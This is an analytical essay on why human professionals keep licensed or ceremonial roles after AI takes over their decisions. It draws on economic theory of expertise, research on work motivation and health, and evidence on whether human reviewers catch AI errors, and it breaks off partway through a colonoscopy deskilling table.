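A licence makes it illegal for anyone without one to do certain work, while a reserved title, such as certified translator in Quebec, only stops other people from using the name. Hartley and Kleiner (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, estimate that the share of workers with a licence ranges from roughly 14 per cent in Denmark to more than 40 per cent in India and South Africa. AI can draft an Indian company's accounts, but only a chartered accountant can certify them, according to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026). Medicare's rule about who reads a scan has a similar effect. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats licensing as an extra cost of replacing a professional. An employer must add the risk of breaking the law to the price of the software, so even very cheap software can cost more than employing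 a professional.

Liability means somebody must pay compensation or face punishment if a decision is wrong. California, for example, makes insurers name the professional responsible for refusing a doctor's request. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) argues that legal and commercial risk does more than AI's limitations to keep people involved in the occupations most exposed to AI. This conclusion partly follows from the paper's method, which builds a penalty for risk into its estimates of how far AI can replace each occupation. Liability also explains less than it seems to, because a company can pay compensation too, and a person can be blamed for a decision they didn't control.

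Some clients prefer a human, just as chess spectators watch grandmasters instead of stronger programs. This preference is stronger for some jobs than for others. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), people rated AI hiring decisions without human review as less acceptable than classroom lectures by a robot. But survey ratings of acceptability may not predict what people will pay for.

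Dismissing staff can be expensive or illegal, and the German bank moved its surplus service staff into loan consulting partly because it did not want to dismiss them. Employers can also avoid dismissals by hiring fewer people. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) tracks American occupations from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026. Where an occupation's exposure to AI had risen by about 12 points more on a 100-point scale, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 per cent, although total employment held up. Unemployment did not rise among young people from these occupations, which suggests that employers hired fewer of them rather than laying more off. This is indirect evidence about the cost of dismissal, because employers may have found experienced staff more useful. The decline also came mostly from office and customer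 service jobs, not from the professions.

Finally, the person may have other useful work to do. Radiologists, for instance, advise colleagues and carry out procedures. AI can also create tasks, and employers in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) expected overseeing AI to become a larger part of their staff's work. Whether people can earn a good living from the remaining tasks depends on how many others could do them.

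### Autor and Thompson's economics of expertise

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that automation can raise or lower the pay of workers who stay in an occupation, depending on which tasks it removes. If it removes the easier tasks, the remaining work needs scarcer skills and pays better, but employs fewer people. Pay falls when automation removes the expert tasks, because more people can then do the job.

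Computers changed the work of two kinds of American clerk in different ways. Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements. Computers took over much of this, leaving them with problems that required specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks used to check stock against specifications and compute prices. Once computers did these things, much of the remaining work was counting, weighing and shelving.

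| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Their theory assumes that workers can do any task at or below their level of expertise. Each occupation combines tasks of different levels, and everyone in it must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. Machines take over the easier expert tasks first, then the harder ones. Every occupation also keeps some generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that need no special training and that machines cannot do.

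On a scale of expertise from 0 to 1, let *e* be a worker's level, *h* the level of the occupation's hardest task, and *I* the level that automation has reached. The worker can enter the occupation if

*h* ≤ max(*e*, *I*)

Suppose an occupation's hardest task requires expertise of 0.7 and a worker has 0.5. She cannot enter until automation reaches 0.7, even after it passes her own level. Until then, the pay of people already in the occupation rises, because machines do their easier tasks and nobody new can compete for the hard ones. At 0.7, machines take over the last expert task and anyone can enter. Pay then drops suddenly to the level of other work that needs no expertise, and the number of workers jumps. In this formal version, an occupation that loses only its easier tasks does not shrink, except relative to occupations that have opened up to newcomers.

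Autor and Thompson tested the theory on 303 occupations that covered nearly all American civilian employment. They compared the tasks listed in the government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* in 1977 with those in its successor, O*NET, in 2018. They measured the expertise each task needed by the words in its description, assuming that experts develop words for things outsiders rarely discuss. They therefore counted a word as expert if it was uncommon and used mainly in a few subjects. "Elasticity" qualifies because it usually signals economics, but "pernicious", though also uncommon, does not because it appears in writing on many subjects.

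A language model then matched tasks by meaning, so that a new wording would not count as a new task. File clerks, for example, had stopped operating keypunches and started entering data into computer systems. The measure scores executives too low because their task descriptions use vague phrases such as "prepare plans", but it predicts pay well across occupations. One standard deviation more expertise, roughly the difference between a typical occupation and one in the top sixth, was associated with about 18 per cent higher pay in 1980 and 36 per cent in 2018.

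The main results concern change over time, relative to other occupations.

| Change in an occupation over a decade | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise of its tasks rises by 0.1 standard deviations | About 1.8% higher | About 5% lower |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | About 3% higher | About 14% higher |

In the first row, the uncertainty range is about 0.8 to 2.7 per cent for pay and about 1 to 9 per cent for employment. The rows differ because harder tasks reduce the number of people who can do the job, whereas extra tasks increase demand for those who do it.

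These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson looked for changes that computers had probably caused. They used an AI model to identify routine tasks, which made up about half of all tasks in 1977 and two-thirds of those that later disappeared. They then calculated how each occupation's average expertise would have changed if it had lost every routine task. Pay grew about 5 per cent more per decade in occupations with a predicted gain of one standard deviation than in those with no predicted change.

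The employment result is less secure because it appeared only when four collapsed occupations, including telephone operators, were excluded. The theory depends on some human tasks always remaining. That was barely true of those four occupations and may stop being true of others as AI improves.

### An invented example

A hypothetical region has 100 property valuers who earn $40 an hour and need no licence. Each valuation takes an hour to measure the building and an hour to judge its value, so it costs $80, and together the valuers complete 50 an hour. The table shows what might happen if a machine took over either the measuring or the judging. It ignores the cost of the machine.

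| | Valuers | Hourly pay | Price of a valuation | Valuations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | $40 | $80 | 50 |
| A drone does the measuring | 70 | $60 | $60 | 70 |
| Software does the judging | 160 | $30 | $30 | 160 |

When the drone arrives, 30 of the valuers leave because they could manage an hour of judging at a time but not a whole day of it. The other 70 earn more, even though customers pay less, because they no longer spend half their time measuring. This depends on the lower price attracting more customers. If people wanted 50 valuations an hour whatever the price, 50 valuers would be enough, and the 70 qualified valuers would have to compete for the work. Autor and Thompson assume that demand grows enough to prevent this, but they concede that accounting clerks may have lost jobs because demand for their work didn't grow enough.

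When software does the judging, anyone who can measure a building can become a valuer. The original 100 valuers each lose $10 an hour, while a newcomer who earned $25 elsewhere gains $5. The newcomers at the German bank were in a similar position.

### How a licence separates income from authority

Now suppose the law allows only the original 100 valuers to measure buildings and sign valuations, while software still does the judging. Together, the valuers complete 100 valuations an hour. If customers respond to prices as they did in the table, customers will pay about $44 for each valuation. The valuers now earn slightly more than they did before automation, although they no longer judge anything. In terms of the formula, a newcomer has enough expertise to do the job but cannot enter it.

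The theory therefore fails to predict pay in ceremonial roles that require a licence. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, describes such roles in medicine, law and engineering, where the law still requires a licensed person but AI produces more and more of the content. The limited number of licence holders keeps the price up while the cost of producing the decision collapses. Lovén calls these incomes "politically unstable".

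But limiting the number of licence holders keeps prices up only if the work takes up their time. If assistants could do the measuring and each signature took a minute, three valuers could sign all 160 valuations due each hour. The other 97 would have to compete for work or agree among themselves not to. The Cigna medical director who refused about 3,025 claims a day shows how many decisions one licence holder can make when nobody requires them to read the file. A required minimum time for each review would protect jobs as well as patients, so a profession would have reason to support it out of self-interest as well as concern for patients.

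Studies show that licensing usually raises pay. Hartley and Kleiner found that workers with a licence earned 6 to 19 per cent more than comparable workers without one. According to Reason's *Study Finds Occupational Licensing Laws Depress Wages in Other Industries*, the economist Dodini compared pay in the same occupation on either side of American state borders and found a difference of about 8 per cent where only one state required a licence. *Analyzing the Effects of Occupational Licensing on Earnings Inequality* (Bae, Kleiner and colleagues, 2025) found that the American pay advantage grew slightly between 1983 and 2019, so licences as a whole kept their value while computers spread through offices. However, most licensed workers in those years still made their own decisions, so these studies cannot show whether the advantage would survive if software made the decisions for them.

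Translators fit the theory badly for a different reason. Machines took over the expert task of writing the first draft, and pay fell, as the theory predicts. But employment also fell, although the theory predicts that easier entry would raise it. A likely explanation is that demand for translators has shrunk along with the skill the work requires.

### Jobs that people want a human to do

Economists have also considered what would happen if machines could do every task. In that case, Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, suggest that some "nostalgic jobs" might remain, in which people hire humans merely because they are human. Their examples are priests, judges and lawmakers. They argue that such jobs depend on three conditions:

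- People must be able to tell a human from a machine. A robot priest might understand the human mind better than any human priest, and make deliberate small mistakes to avoid giving itself away.
- People must still prefer the human when the machine's record is as good or better. Well-designed artificial judges might be more accurate and more humane, without the bias and inconsistency of human ones.
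- People must have enough income, from work or from capital, to pay for human services.

If too few nostalgic jobs survived, Korinek and Juelfs warn, wages in general could still fall below what a person needs to live on.

Professional chess now meets all three conditions. Organisers check that players are not using a program, spectators know that programs play better, and enough spectators or sponsors pay. Judges are a less convincing example because defendants do not choose them. Human judges would keep their jobs as long as the law required them, even if every defendant preferred a machine.

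It also matters whether people want a human to decide or only to be present. A parishioner who wants comfort from a priest may not care who wrote the sermon. A defendant who wants a human judge presumably wants that judge to weigh the case, and would feel cheated by one who read out a machine's verdict. Some ceremonial roles may last only because clients do not know they are ceremonial. The German bank's customers, for example, might value its consultants less if they knew software made the decisions.

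### How long each reason may last

The cost of dismissal is a reason to keep existing staff only until they retire, though for a consultant of 30 that could be more than three decades away. It cannot explain why an employer recruits new people into the role, as the German bank did, so there must be another reason.

Legislators can change licensing rules, and some have already tried. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group whose founder also co-founded the software company Palantir. The bill would let a state license a company to diagnose, treat and prescribe through AI without a human supervising each case. The company would hold a provisional licence for two years, then get a full one if its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the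 state took more than 90 days to decide on an application, the company would get the provisional licence automatically once it swore that it qualified. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

Other legislators and doctors' organisations want to keep the human requirement. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The American Medical Association's policy is that AI cannot hold a physician's licence (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*). The association represents physicians, whose incomes depend on these licences, but that does not make its policy wrong.

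California passed a law on insurance refusals in 2024, but in September 2026 its governor vetoed a bill that would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire while requiring a licensed professional to interpret the result. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he also vetoed a bill covering protections for clinicians who overrule software and who is responsible when they do not.

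Liability could move from people to companies before licensing laws disappear. The Cicero Institute's bill would create a provider–patient relationship between the AI service and anyone who relied on it for treatment, so an injured patient might be able to sue the company. Lovén instead suggests a credential that would make its holders strictly liable for any AI output they sign. Holders would then have a strong reason to read what they sign, though they might also demand high fees for the risk.

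Clients' preference for a person is the hardest of the five reasons to predict. It has kept professional chess going for the roughly twenty years since programs overtook the best players, but translation customers stopped using human translators once free machine translation was good enough. The tasks still left to people may not last long either. The seed sorters regained their standing by explaining what the machine's images meant, but a future version might produce those explanations itself.

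### How to tell whether the law is holding a job in place

Whether employers keep a role when no rule requires it suggests how much they value it. Many American states require health insurers to have a doctor review medical refusals but not approvals, so the two can be compared within a single company. If insurers thought a doctor's signature improved decisions in general, they would presumably pay for it on some routine approvals too. This comparison is only suggestive, because a wrongful refusal can harm a patient and lead to a lawsuit, which makes refusals more worth checking.

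Dodini's comparison across state borders is a stronger design. If one state passed the Cicero Institute's bill and its neighbour did not, researchers could track the number of clinicians and patient outcomes at similar clinics on both sides of the border for several years before and after the change. They would have to account for insurers that still required a human signature and clinics that were slow to adopt the technology.

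If the clinics in the first state kept their clinicians anyway, the legal requirement had not been preserving those jobs. If they dropped the clinicians and patients did equally well, the requirement had preserved jobs without protecting anyone's health. But if patients did worse, the clinicians had been useful, and the law had been making clinics pay for something they did not value.

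## What losing authority does to a worker's sense of purpose

A licence can keep an expert in a well-paid job after software has taken over the decisions, but the expert may find the job pointless. How likely this is depends on what people get from work besides pay, and how much of that comes from having a say in the outcome.

### What almost any job provides

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda approached the question by studying people who had lost their jobs. In the early 1930s she and her colleagues observed Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time than before but borrowed fewer library books. In *Employment and Unemployment* (1982), Jahoda listed five benefits that employment provides without anyone having planned them. Workers whose role has become ceremonial still get several of these benefits.

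| Hidden benefit | What happens to it in a ceremonial role |
|---|---|
| A structure for the day | It stays |
| Contact with people outside the family | It stays, and may grow if the expert spends more time with clients |
| A share in a collective purpose | The organisation still has its purpose, but the worker contributes less to it |
| Status and identity | The title stays, but respect may fall if people learn who makes the decisions |
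| Regular activity | It stays, though less of it takes skill |

By this list, a ceremonial job is much better than unemployment, even apart from the pay. But Jahoda was mainly comparing having a job with not having one, so her list does not explain why the German bank's established loan consultants felt reduced to data entry even though they still had most of these benefits. Explaining that requires a theory of what makes one job more motivating than another.

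### Hackman and Oldham's formula

Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, argue that people find work rewarding when they learn that they personally have done well at something they care about. They must therefore find the work meaningful, feel responsible for how it turns out, and know the results. Skill variety, task identity and task significance make work meaningful, and a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Autonomy makes people feel responsible, and feedback tells them the results. Hackman and Oldham combine the five in a formula:

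motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

The textbook chapter *Motivational Principles as Applied to Supervision* uses a teaching version with totals from 1 to 125, which corresponds to rating each feature from 1 to 5.

Suppose a council employs an officer to decide which disabled residents get a grant to adapt their homes. She visits them, judges what they need, approves or refuses the grant, and sometimes sees the finished ramp or bathroom. The council then gives the decision to software. She still makes the visits, but now she types in what she finds and tells the residents the result. The scores below are invented.

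| Feature | What it measures | She decides | Software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | How many different skills the job uses | 4 | 3 |
| Task identity | Whether she completes a whole piece of work | 5 | 3 |
| Task significance | How much the job affects other people's lives | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomy | How much freedom she has in her work | 4 | 1 |
| Feedback | How clearly the work shows her how well she is doing | 3 | 2 |
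| **Motivating potential** | | **56** | **about 7** |

Losing autonomy alone would have cut the score from 56 to 14. Feedback falls too, because a well-chosen ramp now reflects the software's judgement rather than hers. Significance stays at 5 because a ramp matters as much to the resident no matter who approves it, though the officer might rate it lower if she thinks the resident would have got the same answer without her. If the council let her overrule the software in difficult cases and her autonomy rose to 3, the score would be 22.

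Much of this fall comes from multiplying the scores. Hackman and Oldham designed the formula so that a job with almost no autonomy or feedback would score close to zero, however meaningful it was in other ways. If the five scores are added instead, the officer's total falls by only a third, from 21 to 14. Fried and Ferris's 1987 review of nearly 200 studies found that a simple sum predicted workers' reactions better than the formula did. The officer has probably lost a good deal, but the fall from 56 to 7 exaggerates the loss.

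Hackman and Oldham tested their theory on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations. The score correlated 0.48 with internal motivation (how far people's feelings depended on doing the job well), 0.43 with general satisfaction, and only 0.24 with managers' ratings of performance. Employees described both their jobs and their feelings in the same questionnaire, so a cheerful person may have rated everything highly, which would inflate the first two correlations. The test also compared people in different jobs at one time and did not follow anyone who lost authority while staying in the same job.

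The theory also predicts that people who strongly want to learn and develop will respond more to a job's motivating potential. If so, a ceremonial role would disappoint an ambitious specialist more than a colleague who mainly wants a steady job.

### Control at work and health

The Whitehall studies of British civil servants are the best-known evidence that control at work matters for health. The first began in 1967 and covered only men. Over ten years, men in the lowest grade died at about three times the rate of those in the highest, although all had secure office jobs or similar work in the same city. Smoking and other familiar risks explained only part of the difference.

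A second study, Whitehall II, recruited 10,308 men and women from 1985 and asked them how much say they had over their work. *Low job control and risk of coronary heart disease in Whitehall II* (Bosma, Marmot and colleagues, 1997) reported the results after about five years. The odds of developing heart disease were 1.93 times as high (uncertainty range 1.34 to 2.77) for people who had low control on two occasions, three years apart, as for those who had high control both times. The link remained after the researchers allowed for employment grade and the usual risk factors. It also appeared when personnel managers rated the jobs, so it cannot be due entirely to gloomy people describing their own work more negatively.

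Later research suggests a smaller effect. *Job strain as a risk factor for coronary heart disease* (Kivimäki et al., 2012) pooled data on nearly 200,000 Europeans and found 23 per cent more heart disease among people whose jobs combined heavy demands with little control. A translator racing to correct machine output fits that description better than a professional who signs a few documents a day. Neither body of research measured purpose, and most of the civil servants with little control had never had much of it. The findings are a reason to take control at work seriously, but they cannot show that an expert who gives up decisions to software will become ill.

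### Experiments on pointless work

Experiments can vary a task's purpose while holding its pay and difficulty constant. *Man's search for meaning* (Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, 2008) describes one that paid 40 male Harvard students to assemble identical Lego figures. Each student got $2.00 for the first figure and 11 cents less for each successive one, and could stop at any time. For half the students, the finished figures accumulated on the desk. For the others, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student was building the next, then handed back the pieces. Students whose figures stayed on the desk built 10.6 on average, and the others built 7.2.

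The median student whose figures stayed intact stopped when the pay fell to $1.01, compared with $1.40 for the other group, so keeping people at the pointless task took about 40 per cent more pay. This may help to explain why ceremonial roles survive when a licence keeps incomes high, because the pay can hold people in work they would otherwise leave. The pay may also lead managers to underestimate the damage. When Ariely and colleagues paid other people to predict the result, most guessed the direction correctly, but on average they expected only about half the actual difference.

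In another experiment, 104 students at MIT searched sheets of random letters for pairs of the letter *s*. For some students, the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it under the student's name. For others, the experimenter put it on a pile without looking, or fed it straight into a shredder.

| What happened to the finished sheet | Sheets completed on average |
|---|---|
| The experimenter looked at it and filed it | 9.03 |
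| The experimenter put it on a pile unread | 6.77 |
| The experimenter shredded it unread | 6.34 |

Ignoring the students' work discouraged them almost as much as destroying it, and the difference between those two groups was small enough to be due to chance. A reviewer whose comments go into a file that nobody opens is in a similar position to the students whose sheets went on the pile. The experiments show that people want their work to have a result and want someone to notice it. But the participants were students doing dull tasks for small sums, and they never had any authority over the task, so the experiments do not test what happens when people lose the power to decide.

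### Graeber's useless jobs

The anthropologist David Graeber argued in *Bullshit Jobs* (2018) that many people do paid work so pointless that even they cannot justify it, though they have to pretend otherwise. One type he described was the "box ticker", who allows an organisation to claim that it is doing something it is not. An insurance doctor who signs refusals without opening the files would fit that description.

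Graeber had assumed that 20 to 50 per cent of jobs were pointless, and came to think that at least 37 per cent were. He relied partly on a poll in which 37 per cent of British workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world. That is a demanding standard for a job to meet, because a job can be useful to customers or neighbours without contributing much to the world.

*Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* (Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 2022) draws on a large European survey that asked employees how often they had "the feeling of doing useful work". In 2015, 4.8 per cent of 29,784 employees across the European Union answered "rarely" or "never", down from about 7 per cent in 2005, whereas Graeber thought the share was rising rapidly. He also expected useless jobs to be common among corporate lawyers and administrators and rare among cleaners and refuse collectors, but the survey found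 nearly the reverse.

| Occupation | Share who rarely or never felt their work was useful |
|---|---|
| Legal, social and cultural professionals | 1.3% |
| Business and administration professionals | 1.9% |
| Cleaners and helpers | 8.1% |
| Refuse workers and other elementary workers | 9.7% |
| Labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport | 15.2% |

Graeber was right that people who feel useless at work also tend to feel bad. British workers who thought their job was not useful averaged 49.3 out of 100 on a wellbeing scale, compared with 64.5 for the rest. Workers were surveyed only once, so part of this gap may exist because depression makes people see their jobs as less useful.

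Refuse collectors do useful work, so Soffia and colleagues looked for other reasons why people might feel their work is useless. Employees were more likely to feel useful if their boss respected them (correlation 0.32), if they could apply their own ideas (0.32), if they had enough time to do the job (0.29) and if they could influence important decisions (0.25). These links are moderate at best, but they suggest that a professional who loses influence over decisions could come to feel useless even in a job that matters to other people, such as the grants officer's.

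The survey predates the present wave of AI, so it can't be used to estimate how many ceremonial roles exist now. It does show that nearly all professionals felt useful in 2015, so they had more to lose than the labourers did.

### Approving what software has produced

Few experiments have come close to creating a ceremonial role. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write a 1,000-word story unaided and another with ChatGPT the next day. They randomly assigned the students to three ways of working on the second story. One group could only approve or reject what the AI produced and was told not to contribute ideas. Another devised and outlined the story before the AI wrote it, and the third worked with the AI throughout.

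Students who could only approve the AI's work were less satisfied than the others and expressed less pride in their stories. One was "far from proud of" the result. On a scale of 1 to 7, the group's rating of the process's flexibility fell from 5.10 on the first day to 4.31 on the second, or about 0.4 standard deviations. The other groups showed no comparable fall. However, when the researchers compared the changes between groups, the differences in satisfaction and flexibility were not statistically significant.

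The experiment also used ChatGPT 3.5, a weak system by today's standards. The stories that students only approved were less interesting and coherent than those they had helped to shape, so some of the disappointment may have come from approving poor work. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the dissatisfaction to persist with better models because people want creative control, but they did not test this. People who approve an excellent story might feel proud of it or even less necessary.

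*AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) reports on four experiments by Wu, Liu and colleagues, in which about 3,500 participants did tasks such as drafting an email or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Among those who used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it, motivation fell by 11 per cent and boredom rose by 20 per cent. The researchers attribute this to people feeling less in charge of what they had produced with the AI. But motivation fell when participants went back to working alone and had full control. The result suggests that using AI can make ordinary work seem duller afterwards. It provides little evidence about jobs in which AI makes every decision.

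The clearest account from professionals comes from cancer treatment. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed the introduction of radiation-planning software for a year at a North American hospital system with five sites. The software proposed how much radiation to deliver to the tumour and the surrounding organs, and clinicians could adjust the plan. The study involved 42 people, including 15 cancer doctors, 12 medical physicists and 7 dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up the plans. The researchers held 24 interviews, 5 workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched participants think aloud as they worked.

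Planning became 15 per cent faster, which delighted the administrators, but clinicians began to worry that they would become "rubber stampers" of the software's decisions, or "bystanders in their own practice". They expected to keep their jobs but feared that the work would lose its meaning. One asked, if the job came down to signing off, "What's the point of calling me a specialist?"

These clinicians still had the authority to change any plan, so the study records their fear of a ceremonial role rather than their experience of one. Some of them thought they were already drifting towards it, because they approved plans quickly and trusted their own instincts less. An expert can therefore lose a sense of authorship even when the rules stay the same. The study had no comparison hospital and did not measure purpose before the software arrived, so it provides no estimate of how large or common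 the effect was. Workshop participants were also asked to help design a framework for "dignified" work with AI, which may have encouraged them to talk about threats to dignity.

Some staff resisted the drift. One clinician made at least one plan a week without the software, and a physicist ran a weekly contest to predict its output, with a coffee for the winner. Partway through the year, the researchers added a display showing which colleagues had changed a plan and why. One physicist enjoyed watching colleagues correct the AI's mistakes because it "reassures me that I am still needed".

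### What can replace the lost authority

AI can also remove work that people are glad to lose. In *A blessing and a curse*, Sartirana and Salvatore (2025) review research on professionals and find that AI can take over repetitive tasks, leave more time for clients and help junior staff learn faster. They also find risks of the opposite effects, since checking AI output can itself become repetitive. The effect depends largely on which tasks AI takes over, as it does for pay in Autor and Thompson's theory.

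For *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well, then used a language model to estimate ratings for 10,131 tasks. The tasks most exposed to AI, meaning only that AI could plausibly do them or speed them up, scored higher for happiness and for freedom in how to do them. Less exposed tasks involved more personal contact and relationship-building. The differences were small on average. The model's ratings also linked exposure to creativity, but the workers' own ratings did not confirm this.

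These results support both sides. AI may take over tasks that people enjoy for their freedom, but the remaining tasks can be meaningful for another reason. Suppose the council uses the grants officer's saved time to let her help residents choose a design, deal with the builders and return when the work is finished. The software still decides who gets a grant, but her scores might rise to 4 for variety, 4 for identity, 3 for autonomy and 4 for feedback. With significance still at 5, the formula gives 52, almost as high as before automation. The seed sorters who learned to interpret their machines' images made a similar recovery in real life.

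This works only if the employer lets staff keep the time saved. At the cancer centres, an administrator told Ehsan and colleagues that the board wanted a 20 per cent rise in productivity. If the council doubles the officer's caseload instead, she will have neither the decision nor the time with residents.

More optimistic studies mostly concern people who still take part in decisions. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* concludes that working with AI can moderately increase motivation by making work more meaningful and giving people confidence in their creativity. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* describes research in which employees found working with AI more meaningful when they took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome. People in ceremonial roles often remain accountable for decisions they no longer help make.

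### Whether distress leaves with the incumbents

At the German bank, newcomers were content with the job that had disappointed the established consultants. When newcomers replace retiring staff, average job satisfaction can rise even if nobody's feelings change, and an employer might take the rise as proof that the problem is disappearing. Suppose 80 incumbents rate their job 2 out of 5 and 20 newcomers rate it 4, for an average of 2.4. If some years later there are 20 incumbents and 80 newcomers, and each group gives the same ratings as before, the average is 3.6.

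Such a rise in satisfaction could still be a real improvement, because people who dislike making hard decisions may suit the new job better than the people the old job attracted. But newcomers may also be satisfied only because they have never had authority, and asking them how satisfied they are cannot show which explanation is right.

To test whether the newcomers are really content, an employer could give a random half of them the power to overrule the software for six months, then ask whether they would accept slightly lower pay to keep it. Their contentment would look genuine if most gladly gave the power back, but if they wanted to keep it, they had probably been content only because they expected little. The employer should also follow the incumbents, including those who resign, to learn whether any come to like the job or the unhappy ones leave.

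Many newer translators and mathematicians, having trained for work that machines now do, were less enthusiastic than the bank's newcomers. Distress at losing authority may therefore fade if a profession's entry requirements fall too, but persist if people still spend years learning to make judgements that software will make for them. A law that allows only fully qualified professionals to sign off decisions would keep that long training in place, so each new generation could arrive expecting to make those decisions.

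## Whether a nominal human reviewer still catches errors

A law that requires a professional to approve an AI system's decisions protects the public only if the professional's review prevents more harm than it causes. Reviewers correct some of the AI's mistakes, but they also overrule it when it is right. The value of their review depends on the balance between the two and on how often the AI is wrong.

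### When review reduces errors

Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of the AI's correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a clerk in a tax office checks 1,000 assessments that software has produced, and wrongly changes 1 per cent of the correct ones.

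| Software's error rate | Errors in 1,000 assessments | Correct answers the clerk spoils | Share of errors she must correct to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| 2% | 20 | 9.8 | 49% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 99% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 9.95 | Impossible |

The more accurate the software becomes, the better the clerk has to be. In the last row she would do more harm than good even if she found every mistake. Chess players who teamed up with programs ran into the same problem as the programs improved.

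This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose the software makes 10 errors, and the clerk corrects 5 of them but spoils 10 correct answers, so the total rises to 15. If one of the errors she corrected would have made a family lose its home, while each one she introduced costs somebody €50 and requires a phone call, her review was still worthwhile. The formula can account for this if each side is multiplied by the average harm of the errors it counts. If the errors she corrects do ten times as much harm as those she introduces, then at a 1 per cent error rate she needs to correct only about 10 per cent of the software's errors.

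Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise judge human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. People often do poorly by a related standard. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a survey of over a hundred studies in which people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy where the AI was better than the people and increase it where the people were better, as the formula would predict. However, a team that does worse than the AI alone may still do better than the person alone.

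### Why reviewers miss errors

One reason human reviewers miss errors is automation bias, which led radiologists to accept false automated suggestions about mammograms. London police officers who checked a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct at three times the true rate, according to *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021).

Training in AI may not be enough for doctors to catch its errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Some received language-model advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it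 came from an AI or a human expert.

Deferring to a more accurate system can also be reasonable. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the argument that if an authority reliably outperforms you, mixing your own opinion with its verdict will only lower your accuracy. A reviewer who follows this advice completely has a *c* and an *f* of zero, so she corrects no errors and spoils no good answers. Lange prefers that people treat the AI's answer as strong evidence but reconsider it in some situations, such as when the case lies outside the area where the system has proved itself, or when they know something it probably did not take into account. In those situations a reviewer has the best chance of correcting errors without spoiling good answers. The Chinese loan officers, for example, added more when they used information that was hard to put into a database.

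It is hard to stay alert for rare errors. If software is wrong once in 200 cases and a reviewer handles 40 cases a day, she will see about one error a week, which gives her little practice at recognising mistakes. She could approve every case and still be right 99.5 per cent of the time.

Many reviewers also lack time or information. Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the files. Even a conscientious doctor may be unable to tell that a system works badly. Hundreds of American hospitals used software that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alarms were false. As Sánchez points out, a doctor sees one alert at a time and cannot judge how well the software performs across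 all patients. Gaube and colleagues therefore want other people to monitor a system's overall results while the frontline reviewer checks individual cases.

Pressure to agree with the software can keep a capable reviewer from correcting its errors. At NaviHealth, for example, case managers risked dismissal if they strayed from the software's forecasts. Legal liability can also create this pressure, since doctors who reject a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information, although those who follow a wrong one may be liable too.

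### Whether using AI weakens the reviewer's skill

People who rely on AI may also become worse at the task they are supposed to check. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of the 648 after.

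The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the patients may have differed between the two periods in ways the researchers could not account for. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors' skill recovered.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no lasting loss of skill in Norway (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

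| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

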